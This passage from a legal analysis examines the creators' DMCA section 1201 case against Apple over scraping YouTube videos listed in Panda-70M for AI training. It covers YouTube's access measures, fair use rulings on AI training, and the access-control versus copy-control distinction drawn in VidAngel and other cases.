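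*Green* was a broader challenge. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, looks for security flaws in widely used systems. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell a device for saving and editing high-definition video streams. Neither got the exemption he wanted in 2015, and they sued the government in 2016 with EFF's help. Green received an exemption in 2018.

They eventually dropped the argument that section 1201 was unconstitutional as applied to their own projects and asked the court to strike it down for everyone. They argued that the law was overbroad, because it prohibits too much protected speech along with the conduct Congress may forbid. They also argued that the rulemaking was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

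The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in August 2024. According to a summary by the Association of American Publishers, a trade group that supported the government, the court likened the ban on circumvention to an ordinary ban on trespass, which is not closely tied to expression. The court also held that the exemption process was not a prior restraint that people could challenge in the abstract.

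*Green* does not bind Seeborg either, and it does not rule out a challenge by someone with a specific project that section 1201 prevents. Apple would be a poor candidate to bring one because it would have to show that the First Amendment protects the bulk downloading of other people's videos, even though two appeals courts have compared circumvention to breaking in.

### How courts have treated AI training

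The first major rulings on whether AI training is fair use came in 2025, all in infringement cases. In February, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a Delaware trial court, rejected the fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. ROSS had copied Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal points to train a competing search tool, which was not generative AI. The Third Circuit agreed to hear an early appeal.

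Two rulings from Seeborg's district followed in June. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that Anthropic made fair use of books when it trained language models on them and when it scanned print books it had bought. He did not excuse its downloading of millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but mainly because the authors had produced no meaningful evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model could flood the market with competing works.

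These decisions came from trial judges, whose rulings do not bind one another, and both June cases concerned books. YouTubers suing over a model that generates video might have better evidence of market harm. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Copyright Office took the view in its 2025 report on AI training that assembling a dataset and copying works for training generally infringe copyright unless the company has a licence or a defence.

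Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about how much it matters where a company gets its copies. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads from pirate libraries in light of their eventual purpose, training. The creators can succeed under section 1201(a) without winning that argument.

Fair use can defeat a DMCA claim that depends on infringement, as a second ruling in *Kadrey* shows. The plaintiffs also sued under section 1202, which forbids removing copyright information from a work to enable or conceal infringement. Chhabria ruled for Meta on that claim as well, because the training was fair use and so there was no infringement to conceal. Section 1201(a)(1)(A) does not require infringement, so Apple could not use the same reasoning.

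The Copyright Office's 2025 report suggested that knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should count against fair use, though not decisively. On that view, a finding that Apple had circumvented YouTube's measures could weaken its fair use defence in a later infringement suit, even though section 1201(c)(1) keeps that defence available.

### Digital locks and the open web

Digital-rights groups object that this arrangement makes people ask permission for things copyright law already allows. In its brief in *Green*, EFF complained that people had spent 25 years petitioning the Copyright Office so they could exercise their fair use rights. A platform can quickly add a technical measure to its site, while a user who wants an exemption must wait for the next rulemaking cycle and then persuade the government.

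In *Dmca 1201 stories*, Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argues that Congress wrote section 1201 for encrypted products and that companies are now using it to charge for access to the open web. The charges are aimed mainly at AI companies, but they shut out everyone else too. He thinks that scraping (automatically collecting material from) an open website cannot violate section 1201, no matter how many measures the site uses to block it.

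Masnick was writing about Google's suit against SerpApi for allegedly getting past SearchGuard, which blocks automated searches. A California judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile. The judge noted that some search results contain no copyrighted material, and that Google had not alleged that copyright owners authorized it to run SearchGuard. Neither problem has much to do with whether a website is open. The creators suing Apple avoid both because they own the videos and say they authorized YouTube to protect them.

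Copyright owners reply that so much material is online because access controls are legally enforceable. The Copyright Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures* argues that these controls encourage owners to release works in new formats, and that bypassing one can do the same kind of harm as infringement even when nothing is infringed. Ted Entertainment told Seeborg that scraping a video earns its creator no advertising money and adds nothing to its view count. The creators argued that without protection for videos that people can stream but not take, owners like them "would never" offer works for streaming.

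"Never" is an exaggeration, since creators have been uploading videos to YouTube for years even though anyone can find a tool to download them. The more modest claim is reasonable, and it matches what Congress intended. *MDY* cites a House committee that wanted to support services such as pay-per-view, in which a customer in effect borrows a work without keeping a copy.

But this does not fully answer EFF's argument. Owners can already sue people who copy their work unlawfully, so section 1201 matters most when the copying is lawful or the owner cannot easily bring an infringement claim. If the creators are right, a platform's choice of technology can make it unlawful to obtain a video for a purpose that copyright law permits. The Ninth Circuit said in *MDY* that such concerns are for Congress, or for the Librarian to address through exemptions.

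The same rule would also apply to individual video makers, including the Kleins. Someone making a reaction video may need a clip of the video they are criticizing. If they download it with yt-dlp, fair use could protect the finished video but, on the creators' theory, not the download. Exemptions exist for excerpts in documentaries and noncommercial videos, but a reaction channel that earns advertising money might not qualify for either.

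## How YouTube delivers a video and what Apple is accused of doing

YouTube's servers send a video to the viewer in short segments rather than as one complete file. The creators say the servers release those segments only to software that passes a series of checks. They accuse Apple of getting its own software past the checks and saving whole videos.

The technical account in the case comes almost entirely from the creators. Google, which owns YouTube, is not a party. Apple's lawyers based their arguments on the creators' description and did not offer their own or say how Apple got its footage.

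### From click to playback

Suppose a viewer opens one of Matt Fisher's golf lessons. As Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs describe it, roughly this happens:

1. The browser asks for the video's page address, the one people see and share. YouTube checks the IP address behind the request (the number that identifies an internet connection) before it serves anything.
2. YouTube sends the browser its player software and some data about the video. The data includes a scrambled signature, which the player needs in order to request the file.
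3. The player unscrambles the signature and produces a working file address, which the viewer never sees.
4. YouTube issues a short-lived link for this viewing session.
5. The player uses the link to request segments of the lesson. With its requests it sends a token showing that they come from YouTube's own player, and the servers check the token before they send any video.
6. The player joins the segments into continuous picture and sound, and discards each one after playing it.

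The viewer only has to click to watch the whole lesson, but the creators stress that the viewer's device never holds it in a form the viewer could "locate, open, copy, or export".

Apple accepts for the sake of argument that YouTube sends videos in segments, but compares this to reading a book one page at a time, where the reader still has access to the book. The disagreement is about the legal meaning of "access", which engineering expertise cannot settle.

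YouTube lets subscribers to its paid Premium plan download videos. According to the creators, a video saved this way plays only inside the YouTube app, cannot be moved to another device and stops working offline after a limited time. Apple's lawyers noted that the creators allege that YouTube encrypts the video itself only for these downloads. Nobody claims that Apple got the footage through Premium.

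### The five measures

The creators' lawyers added this detail in stages. Their original complaint against ByteDance referred generally to streaming-only delivery, usage limits and access controls. After ByteDance moved to dismiss, they amended it to allege five separate measures, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Video creator Ted Entertainment now alleges YouTube videos have not just 1* (2026). The complaint against Apple listed five from the start. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Ted Entertainment files 1st amended complaint v. Apple to add more allegations* (2026) reports that the July amendment added more detail about how the measures control access. The lawyers chose what to list, and YouTube's engineers might divide the system up differently.

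The rolling cipher scrambles the signature in step 2. It tests whether the requesting software can perform the right transformation, which YouTube changes periodically. Ted Entertainment compared the cipher to a lock that keeps changing its combination.

The creators describe the cipher in two ways. In one paragraph of the original complaint, they say that YouTube encrypts the file address. In another, they say that software must process a scrambled signature before the server will deliver the file. If the cipher only hides the address, anyone who learns the address can get the file. If the server requires a valid signature, the address alone is not enough. Much of the factual dispute with Apple is about which description is correct.

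Each short-lived link carries an expiry time and details that tie it to a particular session and a particular viewer's software. Once the time runs out or the session ends, the server refuses to deliver the file, so a link may stop working within hours.

YouTube uses proof-of-origin tokens to check which software is requesting a video. Its player generates them during playback, and the creators say other software has no ordinary way to obtain a valid one. In the original complaint, they said that YouTube denies or "degrades" requests with missing, forged or reused tokens, but they did not explain what a degraded response is. If it means a lower-quality video, the token requirement restricts access less than it would if YouTube refused those requests entirely.

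YouTube counts the requests from each IP address and, if an address makes too many, slows its requests (rate limiting) or blocks it (IP blocking). A program that has a working file address for one video may therefore still be unable to collect thousands of videos from the same connection.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell people from bots, often by asking them to pick out objects in grainy images. YouTube shows one when traffic looks automated, and the requester gets no more video until they solve it. An ordinary viewer may never see one.

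Apple's lawyers call the cipher, links and tokens "Playback Connectors", and call IP blocking and CAPTCHAs "Automation Detectors". Both names play down the idea that anything is being blocked, but the grouping is useful because the creators say that every playback goes through the first group, and that YouTube uses the second only when it detects suspicious behaviour.

### A list of videos without the videos

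Panda-70M is the dataset that links the creators to Apple. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, derived it in 2024 from a larger dataset called HD-VILA-100M. By the creators' count, Panda-70M covers 3,098,462 YouTube videos divided into about 70.8 million clips.

The dataset identifies each clip by a web address, a video identifier and a timestamp, but doesn't include the footage. A video model learns from the images, so someone still has to fetch each video.

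Snap released the list for non-commercial research only. The creators say Snap had no rights in their videos to grant or withhold, and that it gave other companies a roadmap for taking them.

The plaintiffs also argue that every clip requires a separate visit to the source video, and therefore a separate act of circumvention. This is technically doubtful, because a program could download a video once and cut all 23 clips from the saved copy. The number of acts matters mainly for damages.

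The creators tie the list to Apple by quoting the data section of the STIV study, "our data sources include Panda-70M". Fourteen named Apple employees were among the study's authors.

That sentence shows that Apple used the list, but not how much of it. The amount matters most for Fisher, who has only eight videos on the list. If Apple had taken a random tenth of the videos, the chance that it took none of Fisher's would be about 43%. It would almost certainly have taken some of Ted Entertainment's 438 videos. Researchers usually choose training clips by quality rather than at random, so the real odds could be higher or lower.

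The word "include" also means Apple had other sources. The creators believe some of these were undisclosed datasets of YouTube material, but they do not name any.

### What Apple allegedly did about each measure

The creators make an allegation about each measure. They plead some of these allegations expressly "on information and belief" and infer others from what any program downloading on this scale would have to do.

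| Measure | What Apple allegedly did | Basis for the allegation |
|---|---|---|
| **Rolling cipher** | Used yt-dlp or a similar program to reproduce the player's unscrambling and fetch the files directly | Information and belief |
| **Short-lived links** | Kept obtaining new links as the old ones expired | Inference: an automated downloader could not continue otherwise |
| **Proof-of-origin tokens** | Extracted, imitated or reused tokens outside YouTube's player | Inference: outside software cannot generate its own |
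| **IP blocking and rate limiting** | Switched between IP addresses, using virtual machines or cloud computers | Information and belief, supported by the number of videos |
| **CAPTCHA challenges** | Spread requests over many machines and changed IP addresses to avoid or escape the puzzles | Inference: bulk downloading would trigger them |

The wording of an allegation is a poor guide to the evidence for it. The creators say at the start of the original complaint that everything in it rests on information and belief, except facts about themselves and what their lawyers' investigations found. For example, they state without qualification that Apple also scraped YouTube on its own to build separate datasets, but they give no source.

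The plaintiffs rely on the study, the published list that includes their videos, and YouTube's terms of service, which prohibit downloading without permission. They also cite a 2024 Bloomberg interview in which Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, said that downloading "transcripts or video bits" would clearly violate those terms, though he was discussing OpenAI, not Apple. None of this material shows an Apple computer downloading a video.

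The creators infer that Apple rotated IP addresses. They say that YouTube would have blocked a single machine almost immediately, and that Apple needed too many videos for any other explanation to be plausible.

Snap's paper on Panda-70M is dated 29 February 2024, and the STIV study is dated 10 December 2024. If Apple fetched every video on the list between those dates, it downloaded an average of nearly 11,000 a day. No team of people could do that by hand, and the creators say YouTube's blocking system exists to stop this kind of traffic.

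This makes automated downloading very likely if Apple fetched the videos itself, but it is much weaker evidence that Apple did so. Apple may have used only part of the list, or another organization may have supplied the files. The creators seem aware of this possibility, because they accuse Apple of acting "directly and through agents, contractors, and affiliates" and want discovery to cover any data it bought from third parties.

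### The dispute over paragraph 59

Apple read the amended complaint to mean that YouTube stores each video unencrypted at a permanent file address that anyone with an internet connection can visit, and that the cipher, links and tokens only help YouTube's player find that address. Apple's lawyers added that Panda-70M already supplied the addresses, so Apple had no reason to use a descrambling tool. They argued that it could have accessed the files directly, without encountering any of the measures.

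The creators replied that they had alleged the opposite. They quoted paragraph 59 of the amended complaint, where they deny that any video file is ever "available at a static, unsigned, publicly accessible location". They also allege there that every request for file data must include valid, unexpired and cryptographically signed information generated by YouTube's own processes. In paragraph 58, they allege that the cipher applies to every playback of every video, whoever requests it.

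Apple is right that YouTube does not encrypt the stored files that its player streams, and the creators do not claim otherwise. They answer that a lock on a door controls access to a room even if nothing inside is locked.

Apple has weaker support for calling the file addresses static. It cites paragraph 59 for this too, but "static" is Apple's own word. Its lawyers put quotation marks around "file URL" but never around "static", and in the sentence the creators quote, the word appears only in a denial. The creators had already pleaded in April, before seeing Apple's first motion, that an automated system "cannot rely on a static link" and must keep getting new ones.

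Still, the creators' own wording gives Apple's reading some support. They refer to "the file URL" as though each video had one lasting address, and they say YouTube issues its temporary links "after a valid media URL is generated", which suggests a more permanent address underneath. Most likely, each file has a fixed location on YouTube's servers, but the servers respond only to requests that carry a current signature. In that case, each side would be describing part of the system correctly, but Apple would still be wrong that anyone could visit the address and take the file.

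Apple's argument about the dataset has a similar problem, because it works only if the addresses in Panda-70M are file addresses. On the creators' account, file addresses are hidden from viewers and soon expire, so a list published for other researchers would make sense only if it contained page addresses. The creators also say that people use yt-dlp by giving it a video's URL. If that URL is the page address, someone with the list would have an obvious reason to use yt-dlp, because they would know which video they wanted but not how to get the file.

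The two sides also disagree about where YouTube's blocking system operates. Apple's lawyers argued that IP blocking and CAPTCHAs protect the YouTube site, while the creators accuse Apple of going directly to the servers instead of through the site. If both are right, Apple might never have encountered either measure. The creators answered that YouTube checks the IP address at the start of every request, before it serves any content. They had also pleaded in April that YouTube can block an address from its servers altogether.

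On a motion to dismiss, a judge must prefer the creators' express allegation in paragraph 59 to Apple's inference from the paragraphs around it, though neither would count as evidence at trial.

### The evidence that would settle it

Google could resolve most of the technical dispute. The main question is whether its servers deliver a video file when the request has no valid signature, the link has expired or the token is missing. Google's design documents and server settings should show this, and its engineers could testify about them. A neutral expert could also test the system with Google's cooperation. Because Google is not a party, the creators or Apple would probably need a subpoena to get this evidence.

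If the servers refuse all such requests, the open back door in Apple's argument does not exist. If they deliver the file anyway, paragraph 59 is wrong, and the cipher does little more than hide an address. The servers might also treat the measures differently, for instance by requiring a valid signature but accepting requests without a token. That would not necessarily defeat the creators' claim, because they plead that getting past any one of the measures is enough.

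The evidence has to show how YouTube worked when Apple got the footage, probably in 2024. YouTube changes its cipher regularly and may have tightened or relaxed other measures since then. The creators allege that all five measures were in place at all relevant times, but a test of today's system could not prove that.

The question about the dataset is much easier to answer because Snap published Panda-70M openly, so either side can show the court which kind of address it contains.

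Only Apple is likely to have a full record of what it did. Its download code would show whether it used yt-dlp or something similar, and records from its cloud machines would show whether they switched IP addresses. The dates on the stored videos and any contracts with data suppliers would help show whether Apple downloaded the files itself or got them from someone else. If it got them from someone else, the creators might lose even if they win the argument about YouTube's system.

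YouTube's server logs could provide an independent check, if Google still has them. But if Apple rotated its IP addresses, as the creators allege, the logs would show requests from many apparently unrelated computers, and connecting them to Apple would require the company's own records.

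## Access controls and copy controls

Anyone with a browser can watch Matt Fisher's golf lessons on YouTube for free. Apple argues that this defeats the creators' claim, because a measure cannot control access to a video that everyone can already watch. The creators reply that YouTube gives the public access only through its own player, and that its measures block other ways of reaching the videos. In *Disney Enterprises v. VidAngel* (Hurwitz, 2017), a case about film discs, the Ninth Circuit rejected an argument much like Apple's. Seeborg has to follow that decision, so Apple cannot win merely because the public may watch the videos. The creators still have to show that YouTube's measures do more than stop copying.

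### Apple's two boxes

Apple's July motion centered on an analogy to a painting. If the owner locks the painting in an opaque black box, nobody can see or copy it. If a museum displays it in a glass box, visitors can see it but cannot photocopy it. Apple's lawyers called the black box an access control and the glass box a use control (their term for a copy control), and said YouTube is like the glass box.

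Their argument runs as follows:

1. An access control keeps people from a work altogether, so it blocks every use. A measure that blocks only some uses is a copy control.
2. Anyone can watch the creators' videos on YouTube, and watching a video is access to it.
3. The file on YouTube's servers is the same work as the video on the screen, so a person who can watch the video already has access to the work in the file.
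4. YouTube's measures stop downloading, scraping and bulk extraction, all of which are uses.
5. The measures are therefore copy controls, and section 1201 does not forbid bypassing them.

The creators concede much of the second step. Their amended complaint describes YouTube as giving the public "one narrow form of access" to each work. YouTube also lets uploaders make a video private, but Apple pointed out that Ted Entertainment's videos, with 4 billion views, could not plausibly have been private. The creators still dispute that an access control must block everything, that access to the stream is access to the file, and that YouTube's measures stop only downloading.

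*MDY* requires courts to read sections 1201(a) and 1201(b) so that neither is redundant. Apple also argued that section 1201(b) would have little left to cover if blocking downloads counted as controlling access.

### Apple's support in the legislative history and the cases

Apple found helpful passages in both committee reports on the DMCA. The Senate report, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in *MDY*, places a measure under section 1201(b) if it prevents copying but leaves open access to the work's "plain text", meaning its unscrambled content. It places a measure under section 1201(a) if it limits access to the plain text but does nothing to prevent copying. The passage does not cover a measure that both limits access and prevents copying.

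According to the House report, section 1201(a)(1) does not cover what people do after they have obtained "authorized access to a copy of a work", even if they then circumvent further measures. This strongly supports Apple if YouTube viewers have obtained such access. But the House committee wrote about access to a *copy*, and the creators say a viewer never gets one because the player discards each segment after showing it. The passage is also hard to reconcile with Apple's argument, elsewhere in the same motion, that section 1201(a) is about works and not copies.

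The statement in the legislative history that best fits Apple's argument came from Marybeth Peters, the Register of Copyrights. She told the House subcommittee in 1997 that section 1201(b) dealt with measures that prevent infringement rather than access, giving the example of "a technology that blocks users from downloading copies". The creators have described YouTube's measures in nearly those words. But Peters was a witness, not a legislator, and she did not say how to classify a technology that people must also get past to watch a video.

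The same gap affects Apple's best line from a court. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the Sixth Circuit gave streaming media as an example of what section 1201(b) covers, because streaming lets people watch a work but "prevents them from downloading a permanent copy". That describes YouTube as most viewers experience it. But the case was about printers and toner cartridges, so the court had no streaming technology to examine, and its decisions do not bind courts in California. (Apple relies more heavily on another part of *Lexmark*, about locks that leave a back door open.)

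In *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), a federal trial judge in Los Angeles dismissed a section 1201(a) claim because the plaintiff's works were publicly available, which nobody disputed. The judge did not let the plaintiff amend the claim. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, an article on scraping litigation, quotes the judge's reading that section 1201(a)(1) excludes technologies that "permit access to copyrighted work, but restrict copying".

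The creators' lawyers retrieved the *Hattler* complaint from the court's files and found that the plaintiff had never identified his technological measures, so the judge had none to classify. The judge also ruled in April 2017, four months before the Ninth Circuit decided *VidAngel*. Both are good reasons to give *Hattler* little weight. Its rule also does not answer the question here, because everyone agrees that section 1201(a) excludes measures that permit access and only restrict copying. The dispute is over whether YouTube's measures fit that description.

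### The creators' answer

Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs first denied that the measures stop only downloading. They said that YouTube's servers send nothing, even for ordinary viewing, until the player has transformed the scrambled signature and supplied a valid token, so no one can watch without the player. If that is true, YouTube is a black box even in Apple's sense, and viewers do not notice because the player opens it in the background.

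This is the creators' best point because Seeborg can accept it without rejecting Apple's definition of an access control. But it depends on the creators' description of how the servers behave.

The creators' second argument is that Congress wrote "controls access", not "prevents access", and that a doorman who admits only people with invitations controls access to a party even if hundreds of people attend. They also quoted a footnote in *MDY*, in which the Ninth Circuit required only "some degree of control over access". The footnote helps them less than they suggest, because the court was explaining that a measure can qualify even if it is weak or easy to defeat. That is a different question from whether a measure qualifies if it lets everybody in for one purpose and keeps them out for another.

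The creators' argument from the dictionary was less successful. Merriam-Webster's definition of "access" includes the "freedom or ability to obtain or make use of something", and the creators argued that YouTube restricts people's ability to obtain the files. But if access includes the ability to "make use of" a work, every restriction on use is a restriction on access, and the distinction between the two parts of section 1201 disappears. The creators need only the word "obtain", though even that needs some limit, because anyone who copies a work obtains a copy.

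Finally, they relied on *VidAngel* to argue that a measure can control both access and copying, and that bypassing such a measure is unlawful under section 1201(a) even if the defendant's purpose was to copy.

### *Disney v. VidAngel*

Film studios encrypt DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS) and Blu-ray discs with similar systems. Licensed manufacturers receive the decryption keys and build them into their players. A licensed player decrypts a film for viewing but not for copying. Someone who buys a disc gets the right to play it but does not receive the keys.

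VidAngel ran a streaming service that let people watch films without the parts they found objectionable. It bought discs, stored them in a locked vault, and used a program called AnyDVD HD to decrypt one disc of each title and copy the film to a computer. It then cut the film into segments and tagged them for more than 80 kinds of content. A customer would "buy" a disc for $20, choose what to filter out, stream the remaining segments, and sell the disc back for as little as $1 less. VidAngel's customers sold back 99.6% of the time, on average within five hours, and VidAngel mailed a disc to a customer only four times.

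Disney, Lucasfilm, Twentieth Century Fox and Warner Bros. sued VidAngel in June 2016 for infringement and circumvention. The trial judge, André Birotte, ordered VidAngel to stop while the case continued. (Birotte also heard the creators' suit against Snap in 2026 and rejected Snap's version of Apple's argument.) VidAngel appealed and made two main arguments about circumvention.

The first argument was that the studios had authorized it, like every other lawful buyer, to decrypt the discs. Hurwitz followed the Second Circuit's decision in *Corley* and distinguished permission to view a film from permission to decrypt it. The studios had given buyers permission only to watch the disc on a licensed player, and nothing suggested that they had also let buyers break the encryption.

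The second argument was close to Apple's. In its appeal brief, VidAngel argued that the DMCA prohibits circumventing access protections, not copy protections. The studios let buyers decrypt a disc to watch it and objected only to decrypting it for copying, so VidAngel concluded that the encryption was really meant to control copying and belonged under section 1201(b).

Hurwitz gave several reasons for rejecting this:

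- **The text.** Nothing in section 1201 prevents one measure from being both an access control and a copy control, and the Ninth Circuit had already recognized in *MDY* that one could be both.
- **Watching without copying.** A person could decrypt a disc on an unlicensed player and only watch the film. That would be circumvention even though it might infringe nothing, so the encryption does more than protect against copying.
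- **The locked room.** The House committee had compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book. VidAngel said it was more like a guest who has the key and merely photographs what is inside. Hurwitz answered that VidAngel never had the key, because only authorized players get one.
- **What Congress knew.** CSS already existed when Congress passed the DMCA. Hurwitz quoted a statement from the Librarian of Congress's first rulemaking, in 2000, that the drafters could not be presumed to have been unaware of it.

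He also found nothing in the legislative history to suggest that a measure stops being an access control "simply because there are authorized ways to access" the work. He supported this by citing the same page of the House report that Apple now relies on.

The VidAngel decision upheld a preliminary injunction, so the Ninth Circuit found only that the studios were likely to succeed. VidAngel had not raised its copy-control argument before Birotte, and Hurwitz addressed it on the assumption that the company could still make it. VidAngel had also conceded that the disc encryption was an access control, at least when it argued that it had permission to decrypt. The Ninth Circuit therefore did not have to decide what makes a measure an access control. Apple has made no such concession about YouTube.

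### How far YouTube resembles a DVD

The creators say YouTube's system works like DVD encryption. They argue that only YouTube's player can unscramble the signature and produce the tokens, just as only a licensed DVD player has the keys, and that both systems let the public watch without giving viewers a file to keep.

Apple's lawyers drew the opposite conclusion from DVDs. The film on a DVD is encrypted, so a person who has the disc still can't watch it without the keys. YouTube does not encrypt the files that its player streams. The rolling cipher scrambles information needed to fetch a file, but once the file is fetched, any ordinary video program can play it.

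That is a real technical difference, but the statute does not make it decisive. Circumvention includes decrypting an encrypted work, but it also includes avoiding or bypassing a measure in other ways. The Senate committee gave a password as its example of an access control, and Apple quoted that example in its motion. A password on a website usually leaves the stored film or article unchanged and only keeps out people who don't have the password. The creators' comparison to a lock on a door describes the same arrangement, as does the House committee's comparison to a locked room, where anyone who gets in can read the book.

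The lack of encryption makes the creators' case harder to prove. An encrypted film stays locked wherever it goes, so a court does not need to ask how the defendant reached the disc. YouTube's videos are not encrypted, so the cipher protects them only if there is no other way to reach them. The creators therefore have to show that the servers refuse requests that have not been through the cipher, which the studios never had to show about their discs.

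Apple might also argue that YouTube doesn't control access, because it gives its player to anyone who opens the page. But anyone could buy a licensed DVD player too, and nothing in section 1201 requires the owner to charge for access or to turn people away. The important fact in *VidAngel* was that the key worked only inside an approved player. The creators say that YouTube's cipher and tokens are restricted in the same way.

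In a footnote, Apple accepted that a measure could control both access and use if it first controls access, for instance by encrypting the work, and then limits what people can do with it. This seems a fair reading of *VidAngel*, but it brings Apple close to the creators' position. If the servers release no video until the player has dealt with the cipher, YouTube controls access first and limits copying second. Apple therefore has to argue that the servers do not work that way, which is a question of fact. Udio also argued that YouTube's system was a copy control and lost at the pleading stage in New York, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). A California judge also let the creators' case against ByteDance proceed, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

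Apple's worry about section 1201(b) is harder to dismiss. A company that wants to stop copying can build the restriction into the same software that lets people watch. The copy control then also becomes an access control, and bypassing it is unlawful even for someone whose copying would be fair use. If every streaming service does this, the freedom Congress left people to bypass copy controls will be of little use online. VidAngel made the same objection, quoting the Librarian's concern in 2000 that merging the two functions might undermine Congress's decision to treat them differently.

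The Copyright Office calls such measures "merged access and copy controls". In its 2017 report, it rejected a proposal to make exemptions easier to get when a measure has both functions. *VidAngel* leaves a trial judge in California little room to disagree, so the objection is now mainly one for the Ninth Circuit to reconsider or Congress to act on.

### Is the file a different thing from the video?

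Section 1201(a) concerns access to a "work". In copyright law, a work is abstract, while a copy is a physical object that contains it. A novel is one work however many copies the publisher prints. A golf lesson is likewise one work, whether it is on Fisher's camera, YouTube's servers or a disc.

Apple used this distinction to argue that a viewer has already accessed everything there is to access. Someone who looks at a painting through glass has access to it even though they cannot touch the canvas. In the same way, Apple said, someone who watches a video has access to the work wherever the file is stored.

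The creators had helped Apple here by alleging that the audiovisual works are "not … 'files' distinct from those works", and they had pleaded much the same in their first complaint. Apple's lawyers argued that the creators could not now withdraw the allegation, citing a Ninth Circuit rule against amending a complaint to contradict an earlier version.

The creators replied that they had been making a different point, meant to preempt an argument that Apple had taken only technical data and not copyrighted works. If the file were not the work, obtaining it would not be access to a work, and section 1201(a) would not apply. The creators therefore need the file and the stream to be the same work, but they also need access to one not to count as access to the other. They reconcile these positions by arguing that one work can exist in many copies and that the owner can set different conditions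 for access to each.

Both readings cause problems if a court takes them literally. Under Apple's reading, a copyright owner who makes a work available to everyone in one place could not protect it with an access control anywhere else. If a studio let a television channel broadcast a film for free, anyone could then decrypt the DVD, because the public would already have access to the work. That is hard to reconcile with *VidAngel*, where the studios were offering their films through cinemas, discs, downloads, rentals and subscription services. It is also hard to reconcile with the House committee's example of breaking into a locked room to get a book, which is still burglary even if the shop next door sells the same title.

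The creators' reading has the opposite problem. As Apple says, it would leave section 1201(b) with almost nothing to cover. If accessing each copy counts separately, any measure that stops people from obtaining another copy also controls access to that copy.

Both results can be avoided by asking a narrower question, whether a person can see or hear the work *from this copy* without getting past the measure. A person can't watch an encrypted DVD without getting past the encryption, so the encryption controls access, even if the film is also on television. But a person can see a painting behind glass, and can read an e-book that is already downloaded and can be opened but not copied, an example the Copyright Office gave in 2017. The measures in those two cases only control use.

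This approach is consistent with *VidAngel* and preserves a separate role for section 1201(b). It also makes the Apple case depend on how YouTube's servers respond to requests, not on the meaning of "work". The stream and the download come from the same stored file. The cipher controls access to the work in that file if the servers send no part of it without a valid signature, but not if they send it to anyone who has the address.

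*MDY* may complicate the analysis because the Ninth Circuit divided a single work, World of Warcraft, into the program's code, the individual images and sounds, and the live experience of playing in the game world. The publisher's anti-cheating software controlled access only to the live experience, since players already had the rest on their own computers. Apple argued that a video cannot be divided in this way, because the file and the stream contain the same pictures and sound. That seems right, but it does not help Apple much. The players in *MDY* could open their copies of the images and sounds without going through the anti-cheating software, whereas YouTube's viewers, if the creators are right, have no copy that they can open without YouTube's player.

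### The two readings applied to hard cases

The table compares how the two sides' readings would treat conduct other than Apple's. Under the first reading, watching a work lawfully is access to it, and only a measure that blocks every use is an access control. Under the second, the copyright owner can allow access by one route and use access controls to block the others.

| Conduct | Apple's reading | The creators' reading |
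|---|---|---|
| A non-subscriber gets past the password on a film site | Violation | Violation |
| A subscriber uses a ripping program to save the film | No violation, unless the site encrypts the film itself | Violation, if the program defeats a measure that viewing also depends on |
| An unofficial app gets past the rolling cipher to play a free YouTube video | No violation | Violation |
| A viewer records the screen while YouTube's player is running | No violation | No violation |
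| A visitor saves a photograph from an open web page | No violation | No violation |
| A bot gets past a CAPTCHA to collect the same photograph | No violation | Violation |

The paywalled film in the first row is the standard example of a section 1201(a) violation. In *Functional Use Under the DMCA*, Bower (2022) describes a site that uses a password or encryption to admit only people who have paid, and says that a non-paying customer who breaks either violates the section.

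Subscribers are a harder case. Before *VidAngel*, Apple's reading had some support in the courts. In 2012 a federal judge in Los Angeles held that the University of California had not violated section 1201(a) by circumventing DVD protections to copy the contents, because it already had lawful access to the discs. The creators argue that *VidAngel* makes that decision obsolete, and they are probably right, since VidAngel had also bought its discs. Apple can still argue that discs are different because the film on them is encrypted. But it is hard to see why Congress would have wanted to give different protection to two sites that charge the same price for the same film. Under Apple's distinction, if one site encrypted the file and the other only checked each request for a valid token, the law would stop subscribers from ripping the film on the first site but allow it on the second.

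Suppose someone uses an unofficial player to avoid advertisements. The player works out the rolling cipher and plays one of Fisher's lessons without saving a copy. On Apple's reading, this person has only watched a video that anyone may watch.

But then it is unclear what the cipher controls. Copy controls protect the copyright owner's exclusive rights, which is why Duke Law's *Casebook Chapter Fifteen* calls them "rights controls". Watching a video at home is not one of those rights, so a measure that stops someone from watching must be an access control in that respect, or section 1201 does not cover it. *VidAngel* suggests that it is an access control, because Hurwitz treated watching a disc on an unlicensed player as circumvention. This example is the best argument for the creators' reading, but also the one ordinary viewers would like least, because it means that a person can break federal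 law by watching a free video in the wrong app.

A viewer who plays the lesson on YouTube and records the screen has not bypassed any of YouTube's checks, because the player met them all in the normal way. The recording may infringe Fisher's copyright, but it is not circumvention under the creators' theory. VidAngel's analogy of a guest who has the key and takes a photograph fits this viewer well, although it did not fit VidAngel.

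If YouTube added a feature that made screen recordings come out black, it would be a copy control, because it would act on a video that the person was already watching. The creators' reading therefore leaves something for section 1201(b) to cover. An uncomfortable result of that reading is that a person who downloads a video with yt-dlp violates section 1201(a), while a person who records the screen and ends up with much the same video does not. Some contrasts of this kind are unavoidable because section 1201(a) governs how people gain access.

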